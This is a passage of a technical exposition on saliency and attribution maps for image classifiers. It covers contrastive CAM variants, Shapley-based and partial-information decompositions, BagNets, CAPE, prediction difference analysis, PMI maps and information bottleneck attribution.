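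$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{d}\sum_k \left( w_k^y - \gamma\, w_k^d \right) g_k(a,b)\right),$$

where the first sum runs over $T$ similar classes $d$. The comparison strength $\gamma$ sets how much of the similar class to subtract. At $\gamma = 0$ the map is an ordinary Grad-CAM map, and larger values narrow it to finer details. By default, $\gamma$ is 0.6 and $T$ is 3.

A subtraction strength below 1 removes only part of any shift added to all the logits. At the default setting, 40% of the shift stays in the map. In the example, this is enough to move the peak from the ear to the grass, which full subtraction would prevent.

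Zhang and colleagues tested the method on classifiers built on frozen features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They masked the 5% of pixels with the highest map values, measured how much the label's probability fell, and subtracted the fall for the most similar class. Grad-CAM gave the following results with and without the comparison.

| Dataset | Classes | Grad-CAM | Finer-CAM |
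|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 525 bird species | 0.174 | 0.192 |
| CUB-200 | 200 bird species | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| Cars | 196 car models | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| Aircraft | 70 aircraft families | 0.097 | 0.113 |
| FishVista | 414 fish species | 0.177 | 0.193 |

The gains are consistent but modest, and the measure favours the method because both subtract the network's output for a similar class. A standard test that tracks only the label's own probability as pixels are removed showed almost no difference. On Birds-525, comparing with the network's second-ranked class gave a score of 0.198. The third-ranked class gave 0.178 and the fourth 0.174, no better than Grad-CAM without a comparison. The score was highest at a subtraction strength of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues also report that Finer-CAM may offer no advantage when no other class resembles the label, and that it helps little when the classifier's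 prediction is wrong.

Wang and Wang's weighted comparison selects the competing classes automatically. In one of their examples, a network gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a 73% probability of being a northern fulmar and a 22% probability of being an albatross. Blurring the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as evidence against an albatross should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell to below 5%. Blurring the pixels marked by the weighted map raised it to 84%.

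They repeated this kind of test on five datasets, using images where the second-ranked class had a probability above 10%. On the bird photographs, that class started with 29% of the top two classes' combined probability. Keeping only the pixels that supported it and blurring the rest raised its share to 41% with Grad-CAM and 78% with the weighted map. Eriksson and colleagues obtained 46% and 76% in their replication. They remark that a map derived from the probability can be expected to do well on a test that measures it.

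The weighted comparison changes little when the network gives one class a high probability. Eriksson and colleagues found that, for bird photographs where the second-ranked class had a probability below 10%, keeping only the supporting pixels gave the label a probability of 0.98 with both kinds of map. In these images, the remaining probability is often spread over several classes, whose contributions largely cancel out.

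Subtracting only the strongest rival has a different weakness. The maps for the top two classes are then exact negatives of each other, and neither contains any information about the third. In one of Wang and Wang's photographs, only the weighted map showed that the bird's head supported the third-ranked class, shiny cowbird, even more than the top class, groove-billed ani.

### Whole objects and small details

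The distance between two classes affects the map because of their weights. Subtracting the map of class $y'$ from that of class $y$ leaves

$$\sum_k \left( w_k^y - w_k^{y'} \right) g_k(a,b),$$

so a cell gets a high value only if it contains features that the two classes weight differently. Two bird species have similar weights for feathers, beaks and wings in general. These cancel, and what remains is a patch of colour or the shape of a crest. A car has low weights for all of these features, so comparing a bird with a car leaves the whole bird.

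The same applies to the background, such as the water in the earlier comparison of ducks with geese and dogs. Comparison with a distant class therefore tends to highlight the object along with its usual surroundings, while comparison with a similar class may remove both. Zhang and colleagues show an example of a bird on a beach, where Grad-CAM also highlights the beach and Finer-CAM does not.

The choice of comparison class matters even when the classes are similar. In a photograph of an Andean siskin, Grad-CAM highlights the yellow neck and chest. Comparing the siskin with three similar birds, one at a time, highlights the wing in one map, the head in another and the back in the third. All three maps can be right, because each bird differs from the siskin in its own way.

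The average of the other labels depends on the list of labels. For a bird label, the other labels are all birds in a classifier of 200 bird species but mostly not birds in an ImageNet classifier, so the same infoCAM formula makes quite different comparisons. The values of an ordinary CAM are also implicitly relative to the average label if each feature's weights average about zero over the classes, as they often seem to.

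*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?". For a softmax classifier, the first question is incomplete because the probabilities only measure how the labels compare. Someone checking whether a network relies on the bird or the sea might choose a land animal as Q, while a birdwatcher who wants to tell an albatross from a fulmar would choose the fulmar. If the network has made a mistake, the natural comparison is between the predicted label and the correct one. Wang and Wang likewise recommend choosing by purpose, and found that maps of the logit were better at locating objects while maps of the probability were better at separating classes.

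Maps with different rivals are consistent with one another if the subtraction is complete. Adding the map for cat over dog to the map for dog over car gives the map for cat over car. At the ear, for example, the first two maps each have a value of 2, and the third has a value of 4. The maps of one label against each of its $M-1$ rivals therefore determine the map for every other pair, although with 1,000 classes there are 999 of these maps, too many to inspect in practice.

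## How the information in parts adds up to that of the whole image

For a given comparison class, the infoCAM scores of the cells add up exactly to a difference of PMIs for the whole image, apart from any bias terms. Qin and colleagues present this as a way to see how the information in regions accumulates into that of the image. But information from different regions usually doesn't simply add up, because what a region adds depends on which other regions one has already seen. A cell in the last layer may also respond to most of the image rather than to one region.

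### The chain rule

Suppose that someone uncovers an image one region at a time. The chain rule for mutual information gives the total as a sum of what each region adds to those already visible:

$$I(X_1,\dots,X_d;Y) = I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y \mid X_1) + \dots + I(X_d;Y \mid X_1,\dots,X_{d-1}).$$

Each term is the drop in the label's entropy when one more region is revealed, so the intermediate entropies cancel and only $H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$ remains. The order in which regions are revealed affects the individual terms but not their total. In the imaginary bird photographs, where the bird determines the label and the background matches the label 90% of the time, the shares in bits are as follows.

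| Region | Background uncovered first | Bird uncovered first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.53 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Bird | 0.47 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If two regions are copies of each other, the one uncovered first gets all the information, while in the parity case the one uncovered last gets it all. A photograph shows all its regions at once, so nothing in the image makes one order more correct than another.

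### Averaging over orders

One response is to average over all possible orders, as in the last column of the table. The result is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its players. It is the only division that satisfies a few fairness conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the total, players who always contribute equally must get equal shares, and a player who never contributes must get nothing.

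Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, applied this to whole datasets. Their method, SAGE, measures how much a model's average loss falls when it has access to a set of features, and divides the fall among the features by Shapley's formula. If the loss is cross-entropy and the model's probabilities are the true ones, the fall in loss for a set $S$ is the mutual information $I(X_S;Y)$. By the chain rule, the share of region $i$ out of $d$ regions is then

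$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} I(X_i;Y \mid X_S).$$

A region's share is a weighted average of the information about the label that it adds to every possible set of other regions. No share is negative, and the shares add up to the mutual information between the image and the label.

The sum has $2^{d-1}$ terms for each region, so SAGE estimates it by sampling random orders of the regions. In theory, SAGE should fill in missing features by sampling them conditional on the visible ones, but in practice it draws them at random from other examples. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that the scores then reflect less of the information in a feature and more of how the model works.

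To test whether such scores add up, Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand subsets of the features in each of five datasets. They compared each model's performance with the total score of its features. For the four tabular datasets, which included bank records and gene measurements, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. For MNIST, where the features are the pixels of handwritten digits, it was only 0.49. Scoring each pixel by what it reveals on its own did equally well. Scoring it by how much performance drops when a model is retrained without it gave a correlation of −0.45, because removing a single pixel barely affects performance. Neighbouring pixels are highly redundant, which is probably why no single set of pixel scores predicts the value of many different subsets.

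*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, warns that the fairness conditions that Shapley values satisfy don't make the scores suitable for selecting features. Suppose that two regions carry the same 1 bit about the label and a third carries a different 0.4 bits. The scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so keeping the top two regions gives 1 bit, while keeping one of them and the third region would give 1.4. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that Shapley values can also give credit to features that the model doesn't use, such as a background that usually matches the bird.

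Averaging also hides why a region got its score. Two regions that each contain a full copy of a 1-bit label get half a bit each. So do the two squares in the parity case, which determine the label only when they are seen together.

### Separating redundancy from synergy

A second response is to stop dividing the total among regions and to divide it by type. In partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced, the information in two regions has four parts: what both provide (redundant), what only the first or only the second provides (unique), and what only the combination provides (synergistic). They must satisfy

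$$I(X_1;Y) = U_1 + R, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = U_2 + R, \qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y) = U_1 + U_2 + R + S.$$

These three equations have four unknowns, so one of the parts needs its own definition. Williams and Beer defined redundancy by taking, for each label, the smaller of the amounts of information that the two regions provide about it, then averaging over the labels.

*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that this definition doesn't fully capture redundancy. In the standard counterexample, a picture has a 0 or 1 on the left and, independently, a 0 or 1 on the right, and its label gives both digits (00, 01, 10 or 11). Each digit provides 1 bit about every label, so the definition gives 1 bit of redundancy, even though one digit reveals nothing about the other. Critics say the definition compares how much information the parts provide, not whether they provide the same information.

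Others reply that independent cues can still overlap. If both digits are 0, each of them rules out the label 11. They add that the amount of information shouldn't depend on what the labels are called, and renaming them A, B, C and D would remove any sign that a label has a left half and a right half. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 proposed decompositions and find no consensus on which is best.

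With three regions, some reasonable requirements contradict each other. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, showed that their own measures for two sources can't be extended to Williams and Beer's scheme for more sources without negative parts. The usual counterexample has three bits and a label that consists of all three. The third bit is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Any two bits are independent and determine the third, so the label has an entropy of 2 bits. Each bit alone provides 1 bit about the label. If independent bits share nothing, these three amounts don't overlap, so the parts can total 2 bits only if some part is negative.

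The disagreement also affects very simple cases. Suppose a label has two equally likely values, and each of two cues in the image points to the correct one 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each cue carries 0.278 bits about the label. The cues agree in 68% of images, which leaves 0.32 bits of uncertainty, and disagree in the other 32%, which leaves the full 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.54 bits, so the two cues together carry 0.46 bits. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) gives the range of answers that any decomposition without negative parts can produce. For these cues, the ends of the range are as follows, in bits.

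| Definition | Redundant | Unique to each cue | Synergistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least redundancy | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Most redundancy | 0.28 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The second cue adds 0.18 bits to the first, which suggests that it carries some unique information. But the cues are equally reliable, so they are equally useful for any decision that depends on the label, which suggests that neither carries any. The three mutual informations don't determine which is right here, but they do determine the decomposition when one region adds nothing to the other. In the bird photographs, for example, every decomposition without negative parts gives 0.53 redundant bits and 0.47 bits unique to the bird.

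Researchers have nevertheless begun to use such decompositions to measure feature importance. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) introduced Hi-Fi, which splits a feature's importance into unique, redundant and synergistic parts and identifies the other features involved. Van Santen and colleagues show that an information-based version of Hi-Fi gives the first row of the table for two features. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) makes a similar split by masking the inputs of a trained model instead of retraining it, so its results describe what that model uses.

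*Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) divided small photographs into bands of coarse and fine detail. The bands had a lot of redundant and synergistic information about the label but little unique information. This result may partly depend on how redundancy and synergy are defined, since Hi-Fi never finds both between two features.

None of these methods could replace a heat map with hundreds of cells, because the number of parts in a full decomposition grows too quickly. There are 4 parts for two regions, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five.

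### When evidence adds up

Weights of evidence do add up if the regions are independent given the class. This means that, among images with the same label, seeing one region doesn't help to predict another. Then $p(x_1,x_2 \mid y) = p(x_1 \mid y)\,p(x_2 \mid y)$ for every label, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$W(y/y' : x_1,x_2) = W(y/y' : x_1) + W(y/y' : x_2).$$

The two 80% cues meet this condition. A single cue changes the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, so its weight of evidence is $\ln 4$, or 1.386 nats. If both cues point to the same label, the log odds are 1.386 + 1.386 = 2.77 nats, which corresponds to odds of 16:1 and a probability of 16/17, or 0.941. The next table compares the weight of evidence with the two measures of information. The first three rows are for an image in which the cues agree and are right, and the last is an average over all images.

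| Quantity | One cue | Both cues | Sum of two single cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of evidence (nats) | 1.386 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Probability of the label | 0.8 | 0.941 | – |
| PMI (bits) | 0.68 | 0.91 | 1.36 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.278 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The PMIs of the cues can't add up here, because their sum would exceed the 1 bit of entropy in the label. The PMI compares how common the cues are under the label with how common they are overall. Each pair of agreeing cues occurs in 34% of images, rather than the 25% expected if the cues were unrelated, so the pair's PMI is $\log_2(0.34/0.25)$, or 0.44 bits, less than the sum. The weight of evidence avoids this reduction because the overall frequency cancels.

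Regions of real photographs are rarely independent given the class. If one patch of a duck photograph shows water, the patch next to it probably does too. Suppose each of ten such patches, seen alone, favours "duck" by 4:1. Adding their weights would give odds of about a million to one, although the ten together may be little better evidence than one.

A network trained on such photographs has to avoid this double counting, and it can do so without changing the form of its last layer. Suppose that two regions always display the same 80% cue. The correct log odds are 1.386 nats, which the network can produce with contributions of 0.693 and 0.693, 1.386 and 0, or even 2.386 and −1. All of these options give the same predictions and so the same cross-entropy loss. The infoCAM scores add up to 1.386 in each case, but each region alone has a weight of evidence of 1.386, so no division makes both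 scores equal to the weights.

InfoCAM's sum is exact because of the network's final layers, so it holds for any network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, even an untrained one with random weights. It is a sum of real evidence only if the regions are independent given the class, the network's probabilities are accurate, and each cell responds only to its own region. If these conditions hold and all combinations of regions can occur, each score equals the region's weight of evidence, averaged over the rival labels, up to a constant. This is because changing one region while keeping the others fixed must change the network's log odds and the true log odds by the same amount.

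Some evidence can't be written as a sum of scores that each depend on only one part of the image. In the parity case, the label is "match" if two squares have the same colour. Suppose each square contributes its own score for "match" over "mismatch". The two scores would have to add up to a positive number for red–red and blue–blue, and to a negative number for red–blue and blue–red. But the first two sums together contain the same four scores as the last two, so their totals are equal and can't have opposite signs. A network with average pooling can still learn this label, but only if its earlier layers let some cells respond to both squares.

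### What a cell has seen

Ordinary networks allow this because receptive fields grow with every layer. In VGG-16, a standard version of VGGnet, a cell in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels. Each further convolution widens the field by twice the spacing between cells, and each pooling layer widens it slightly and doubles the spacing. By the last of the 13 convolutional layers, the field is 196 pixels wide. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a central cell can therefore respond to 77% of the image, but it covers only 0.5% of the heat map, a square of 16 by 16 pixels.

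A high score on the bird's head may thus depend on its feet or on the water. The pixels beneath a cell could carry much less or much more information than the cell's score indicates. Brendel and Bethge (2019) make this criticism of Zhou and colleagues' maps in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, and build networks that avoid the problem.

Their BagNets are modified versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015. They replaced many of the 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which don't take input from neighbouring cells. This limits the receptive field of the last layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version. The network computes class scores for each patch, averages them over the image and applies a softmax. Its class activation map therefore shows the contribution of small, known patches. No patch affects another's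 score, so moving the patches around would not change the prediction.

The accuracy of such a network on ImageNet was surprisingly high for its time. The table gives the share of images whose correct label was among the network's top five guesses.

| Network | Width of patch (pixels) | Share of the image in one patch | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 0.6% | 80.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 2.2% | 87.6% |
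| VGG-16 | 196 | up to 77% | 90.1% |

BagNet-17 matched AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. A network can evidently predict ImageNet labels quite well from many small pieces of evidence, without using information about how the pieces fit together.

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks combine distant parts of an image additively. They divided each image into a grid of square patches and replaced a quarter of them with their average colour, first one at a time and then all at once. In a BagNet whose receptive field is smaller than the gaps between these patches, the separate changes in the logit add up exactly to the joint change. For VGG-16, the sum of the separate changes was strongly correlated with the joint change once the patches were more than about 30 pixels wide. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between patches.

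This suggests that VGG-16 was closer to additive than its receptive field implies. But a correlation doesn't show that the amounts are equal. If masking everything at once always had half the effect of the separate maskings combined, the correlation would still be perfect. The networks tested also date from 2014 to 2016, and the trend towards stronger interactions gives little reason to expect later networks to be additive.

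In a BagNet, a patch's score depends only on the pixels in that patch and is an exact share of the logit. It still needn't equal the patch's weight of evidence, because patches aren't independent. Neighbouring patches share pixels, and even separate patches of water or feathers tend to occur together.

### Adding probabilities instead of logits

Other researchers have tried to make the regions add up to the predicted probability, which is easier to interpret than a logit. An ordinary network doesn't allow this because it averages the logits before applying the softmax. Suppose an image has two cells and two labels. The first cell has logits of 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and the second has 0 and 2. The average logits are 2 and 1, which give "cat" a probability of 0.73. Applying the softmax to each cell instead gives "cat" probabilities of 0.98 and 0.12, which average 0.55.

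Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *CAPE*, therefore changed the prediction to fit the explanation. CAPE applies the softmax in each cell and takes a weighted average of the results as the network's output:

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \sum_{a,b} \pi(a,b)\, p(y \mid a,b).$$

Here $p(y \mid a,b)$ is the probability of the label computed from one cell, and $\pi(a,b)$ is the weight of that cell. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for cells with a high average logit over all classes. InfoCAM subtracts a similar average, but only over the other labels. The average over all classes has no effect on the prediction in an ordinary classifier, but in CAPE it determines each cell's weight.

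Each term in the sum is a cell's share of the label's probability, so a region might, for example, provide 2.9 of a label's 32.9 percentage points. Using CAPE somewhat reduces accuracy. Chowdhury and colleagues tested it with ResNet-50 on photographs of birds (CUB-200-2011), on ImageNet and on images of blood cells from people with and without a form of leukaemia.

| Output layer | Birds | ImageNet | Blood cells |
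|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3% | 76.1% | 90.5% |
| CAPE without retraining | 80.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| CAPE, only the output layer retrained | 82.1% | 74.4% | 90.3% |
| CAPE, trained along with the network | 82.2% | 74.6% | 89.8% |

Retraining fits the new output layer to a softened version of the ordinary layer's predictions. When only the output layer was retrained, the two layers predicted the same label for 89% of bird photographs and 88% of ImageNet photographs. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore caution that CAPE explains only its own predictions, not those of the original classifier.

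CAPE's maps can also score worse than ordinary CAMs on common tests. One test multiplies the image by the map, which darkens regions with low values, and measures how far the network's confidence falls. On ImageNet the average fall was 12.6% for CAM, 17.5% for CAPE with a retrained output layer and 34.7% for CAPE trained along with the network. CAPE scores worse because the softmax exaggerates differences. It highlights what distinguishes a husky from a malamute and suppresses what they share, such as a dog's body, so the darkened image lacks evidence that the network needs.

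Chowdhury and colleagues offer a second map, μ-CAPE, which uses the values from before the softmax. It restores the common regions and reduces the drops in confidence to 12.7% and 10.7%, but its values no longer add up to the prediction. The first map is better for telling similar classes apart. With the retrained output layer, its highlighted regions for the top two labels overlapped by 11% on ImageNet, compared with 84% for CAM.

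A more basic difficulty is that independent evidence doesn't combine by averaging. If two cells each see one of the 80% cues and both favour the same label, the correct probability is 0.941, but any weighted average of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8. CAPE can therefore never be more confident than its most confident cell. On bird photographs outside the training set, CAPE with a retrained output layer was right 82.1% of the time, but its regional shares added up to an average confidence of only 23.5%. Averaging may be one reason for this low confidence, though Chowdhury and colleagues suspect the large number of values that the softmax has to normalise.

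*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* derived a similar formula in 2021 from a hidden-variable model. One branch of the network estimates where the cue is, and another estimates the label given each possible location. The value at a cell is the probability that the cue is there and that the label is correct, and these values add up to the label's probability. On ImageNet, both of the training methods tested lowered accuracy from 74.5% to about 70.5%. On the bird photographs, one method raised it from 70.6% to 71.8% and the other lowered it to 59.6%. CALM's prediction is also a weighted average over cells, so it can't combine several weak cues into a confident prediction unless some cell has already combined them.

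Neither CAPE nor CALM limits which pixels can influence a cell, so a probability assigned to a cell may still come from pixels elsewhere in the image. The problem can be worse in transformers, whose layers let distant patches exchange information. When Chowdhury and colleagues applied CAPE to a Swin transformer, accuracy on the bird photographs was practically unchanged, at 87.1%. But the maps from all the methods they displayed spread widely over the image, and the researchers suspect that the cells of the last layer no longer correspond closely to the image patches at the same positions.

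## Measuring information by removing a region or adding noise

A high value in one cell of a class activation map may be due to pixels elsewhere in the image. One way to measure what particular pixels contribute is to remove them and see how the prediction changes. Another is to add noise inside the network until little more than the signal needed for the prediction gets through. Both approaches produce maps in bits, but removal measures how much a region changes the predicted probabilities, while adding noise measures how much information about the image reaches the later layers. That amount can be thousands of times the entropy of the label.

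### Replacing a patch

An ordinary classifier can't process a photograph with a hole in it, so removing a region means putting something else there. Prediction difference analysis fills the hole with several alternatives and averages the predictions. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted this method from a 2008 technique that removed one feature at a time. Write $p(y \mid x_{\bar R})$ for the average probability of label $y$ once the alternatives have replaced region $R$. The region's score is the change in the log odds:

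$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1-p(y \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x_{\bar R})}{1-p(y \mid x_{\bar R})} .$$

If the probabilities are the true ones, Bayes' theorem turns this into

$$\log_2 \frac{p(x_R \mid y, x_{\bar R})}{p(x_R \mid \text{not } y, x_{\bar R})},$$

which is the region's weight of evidence for the label over its negation, given the rest of the image.

The procedure slides a 10-by-10-pixel window over every position in the image and tries 10 alternatives at each. A pixel's score is the average over all the windows that contain it. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 46,225 window positions, so one map takes 462,250 runs of the classifier. Zintgraf and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per image for AlexNet and 70 minutes for VGG-16.

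The scores can be negative. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face was evidence for the label, while parts of its body were evidence against it. Zintgraf and colleagues think the body was evidence for "white wolf", the network's second-ranked label.

They also made maps from the average change in a logit instead of the log odds. For a photograph of an elephant, the logit maps for three kinds of elephant looked much the same. The maps based on probabilities differed, again because of the comparison class, and showed that the ears distinguished the three kinds.

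### Why the filling matters

The 2008 technique replaced the removed values with values drawn from other examples, ignoring the rest of the input. In photographs, this often puts a piece of one scene in the middle of another. Zintgraf and colleagues instead drew the new pixels from a multivariate normal distribution conditioned on the surrounding pixels. The resulting maps concentrated more on the object, but samples from a normal distribution look like blurred noise rather than real textures such as feathers or snow.

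Yi and colleagues show how replacing a region with noise can give a misleading result. VGG19, a 19-layer version of VGGnet, assigned a probability of 0.44 to the correct label for a photograph of a ptarmigan (a kind of grouse). Replacing part of the bird with normally distributed noise lowered the probability to 0.19, while replacing part of the background lowered it to 0.16. By the formula above, the background provides 2.04 bits of evidence for a ptarmigan, more than the 1.74 bits from the bird.

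Yi and colleagues attribute this to the altered photographs looking unlike anything in the training data, since classifiers tend to lose confidence in such images whatever has been removed. Filling the gap with grey has the same drawback, because the network processes the patch as something grey in the image rather than as missing information. Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised that changing a single pixel measurably affected the prediction. The same problem may partly explain that effect.

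### Maps of PMI and information gain

Yi and colleagues trained a network called PatchSampler on the ImageNet training photographs to produce more realistic replacements for missing pixels. It uses the surrounding area to predict a probability for each possible value of those pixels.

1. Run the classifier on the original image and record the probability of every label.
2. Choose a patch of 8 by 8 pixels and give PatchSampler the surrounding area of 24 by 24 pixels.
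3. Draw eight replacements for the patch, run the classifier on each altered image and average the eight sets of probabilities.
4. Compare the original probabilities with the averages, and assign the result to the pixels in the patch.
5. Repeat for the other patches.

The comparison in step 4 gives two maps. The PMI map shows $\log_2 p(y \mid x)/p(y \mid x_{\bar R})$ for a chosen label. The information gain map shows the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities,

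$$\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\bar R})},$$

which is the average of the PMIs over all labels, weighted by the original probabilities. Both maps estimate what the patch adds to the rest of the image, one of the five meanings of information in a region.

Suppose the classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and that replacing a patch changes these to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2. The patch's PMI is 1 bit for cat, −1.17 bits for dog and −1 bit for fox. Its information gain is the average of these values weighted by the original probabilities, which is 0.7 − 0.23 − 0.1, or 0.37 bits. Prediction difference analysis, which measures the change in log odds, would give the same patch 2.1 bits for cat.

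The information gain map is useful when no label is clearly the most probable. In one example, VGG19's top three labels were zucchini, slug and acorn, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.14. A map for any one of these labels would explain little, but the information gain map showed that the network was responding mainly to a herb at the bottom of the picture.

A PMI map shows the evidence for one label without comparing it with another, so the same region can support two competing labels. For example, the face of a snow leopard had a positive PMI with both "snow leopard" and "tiger", because replacing the face shifted probability from both labels to others. Subtracting one label's PMI map from the other's would give the weight of evidence between the two, given the rest of the image.

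The PMI also becomes very small when the classifier is confident. If replacing a patch lowers a label's probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the PMI is only 0.013 bits, while the weight of evidence is 3.3 bits. PMI values from a confident prediction and an uncertain one are therefore hard to compare.

### The deletion test

To test a map without knowing the right answer, researchers often use the deletion metric. They remove pixels from the image, highest-scoring first, and plot the label's probability as they go. The area under this curve is the deletion score. A low score means that the probability fell early, so the map gave high scores to the pixels that the classifier needs.

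Yi and colleagues applied the test to 5,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. They removed pixels either by turning them grey or by filling them in with a generative network. The PMI map had the lowest average score in both versions, ahead of prediction difference analysis and several methods that search for a mask over the important area. With the generative filling, it also beat four other well-known methods. In a separate test, the classifier grew more confident as they removed regions that the map marked as evidence against the classifier's prediction, which supported the map's negative scores.

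The deletion score depends only on the order of the pixels. For a given image and label, PMI and the weight of evidence rank patches in the same order, because both increase as the label's probability without the patch falls. Averaging over overlapping windows can alter the ranking a little, but the improvement over prediction difference analysis probably comes mostly from the better filling rather than from PMI. Yi and colleagues' other results support this, since PMI maps that used PatchSampler scored better than those that filled the gaps with normal samples, noise, black or the patch's average colour. For the ptarmigan, PatchSampler lowered the deletion score from 0.007 to 0.002, and the map now highlighted the bird.

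The grey version of the test has the flaw PatchSampler was meant to avoid, because the classifier may be reacting to the grey itself. The version that uses generative filling is more convincing, but the test still favors methods that calculate their scores by removing pixels, since it measures the effect of removing them.

A pair of maps took just under 30 minutes to compute on a single graphics card of that period. Drawing two replacements per patch instead of eight gave nearly identical maps in a quarter of the time, and skipping some patch positions cut the time to a couple of minutes.

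### Duplicated cues

If two regions show the same cue, both score close to zero, as the cat's head and tail did in the earlier example. A larger window helps only if it covers every region that shows the cue.

The scores also needn't add up to the evidence in the whole image. In the earlier example, two independent cues are each right 80% of the time. When both are right, their weights of evidence do add up, since each cue provides 2 bits and the image provides 4. But the PMI of each cue given the other is only 0.23 bits, so the two PMIs add up to about half of the image's 0.91 bits.

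The quality of the filling also affects how duplicated cues score. Suppose a network uses only the first of two copies. An ideal generator would restore the first copy from the second, so the first would score zero. PatchSampler fills a patch using only the area around it. If the second copy is far away, PatchSampler can't use it to restore the first, so the network's output drops and the first copy gets a high score. A generator limited to nearby pixels can therefore reveal more about which pixels the network uses, while a better generator comes closer to measuring what the patch adds to the rest of the image.

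### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, are now an obvious choice for filling in removed regions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) suggests using one in prediction difference analysis, but warns that it would make an already slow method slower. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) uses a diffusion model to repaint a chosen region, guided by the gradient of a classifier. The result shows how the region would have to look for the classifier to predict another label, but does not measure how much information the region carries.

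A diffusion model can also estimate information without a classifier. The PMI is symmetric, so one can calculate it from the probability of the image instead of the probability of the label:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x).$$

Here $y$ is usually a caption or a word. *Aligning Text to Image in Diffusion Models is Easier Than You Think* (2025) sets out how to get these log probabilities. Add noise $\epsilon$ to the image and let the model predict the noise. If the model is optimal, its squared error, weighted and added up over all noise levels, gives minus the log probability of the image up to a constant. The constant cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

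$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \frac{1}{2} \int \omega(t)\, \mathbb{E}\left[ \lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_t) \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_t, y) \rVert^2 \right] dt ,$$

where $x_t$ is the image with noise of level $t$, $\hat\epsilon$ is the model's prediction and $\omega(t)$ is the weight. The PMI is high if knowing the caption makes the noise much easier to predict.

A squared error is a sum over pixels, so this PMI can also be written as a sum of one number per pixel. Each pixel's number can depend on other pixels, because the model uses the whole noisy image to predict the noise at any one point.

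*Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (2023) draws such maps for single words. It also maps how much information a word adds to the rest of the caption, which usually highlights the object more clearly and suppresses the background. In one picture of an aeroplane, this second kind of map did not highlight the plane, because the other words already described the scene accurately and "airplane" added no information. Redundancy between words had the same effect here as redundancy between regions.

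*DiffusionPID* (2024) divides the information at each pixel into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. It counts information as redundant only when two words carry the same information about a pixel. The main complaint about Williams and Beer's original definition was that it required only the same amount. All of these maps describe what a diffusion model has learned about images and captions, so they can't show which pixels a particular classifier relies on.

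### Adding noise inside the network

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, introduced information bottleneck attribution (IBA), which leaves the photograph intact and adds noise to the feature maps of an intermediate layer. Let $R$ be the values in these feature maps. IBA replaces them with a mixture of signal and noise,

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_R, \sigma_R^2),$$

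and passes the mixture on to the rest of the network. Every value in every feature map has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the value passes unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ pure noise takes its place. The noise has the same mean and variance as the feature normally has, so the later layers receive values in their usual range.

The method then looks for the noisiest mixture that still gives the right label, by minimising

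$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta \mathcal{L}_I .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss for the label, $\mathcal{L}_I$ measures how much information passes through, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that information is penalised. The procedure starts with almost no noise ($\lambda$ is about 0.993) and runs for ten optimisation steps. Each step uses ten copies of the image with different noise, so a map needs about 100 runs of the network. Schulz and colleagues smooth the values of $\lambda$ over neighbouring locations because the map otherwise shows a grid pattern. They then add up the information over the feature maps at each location and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

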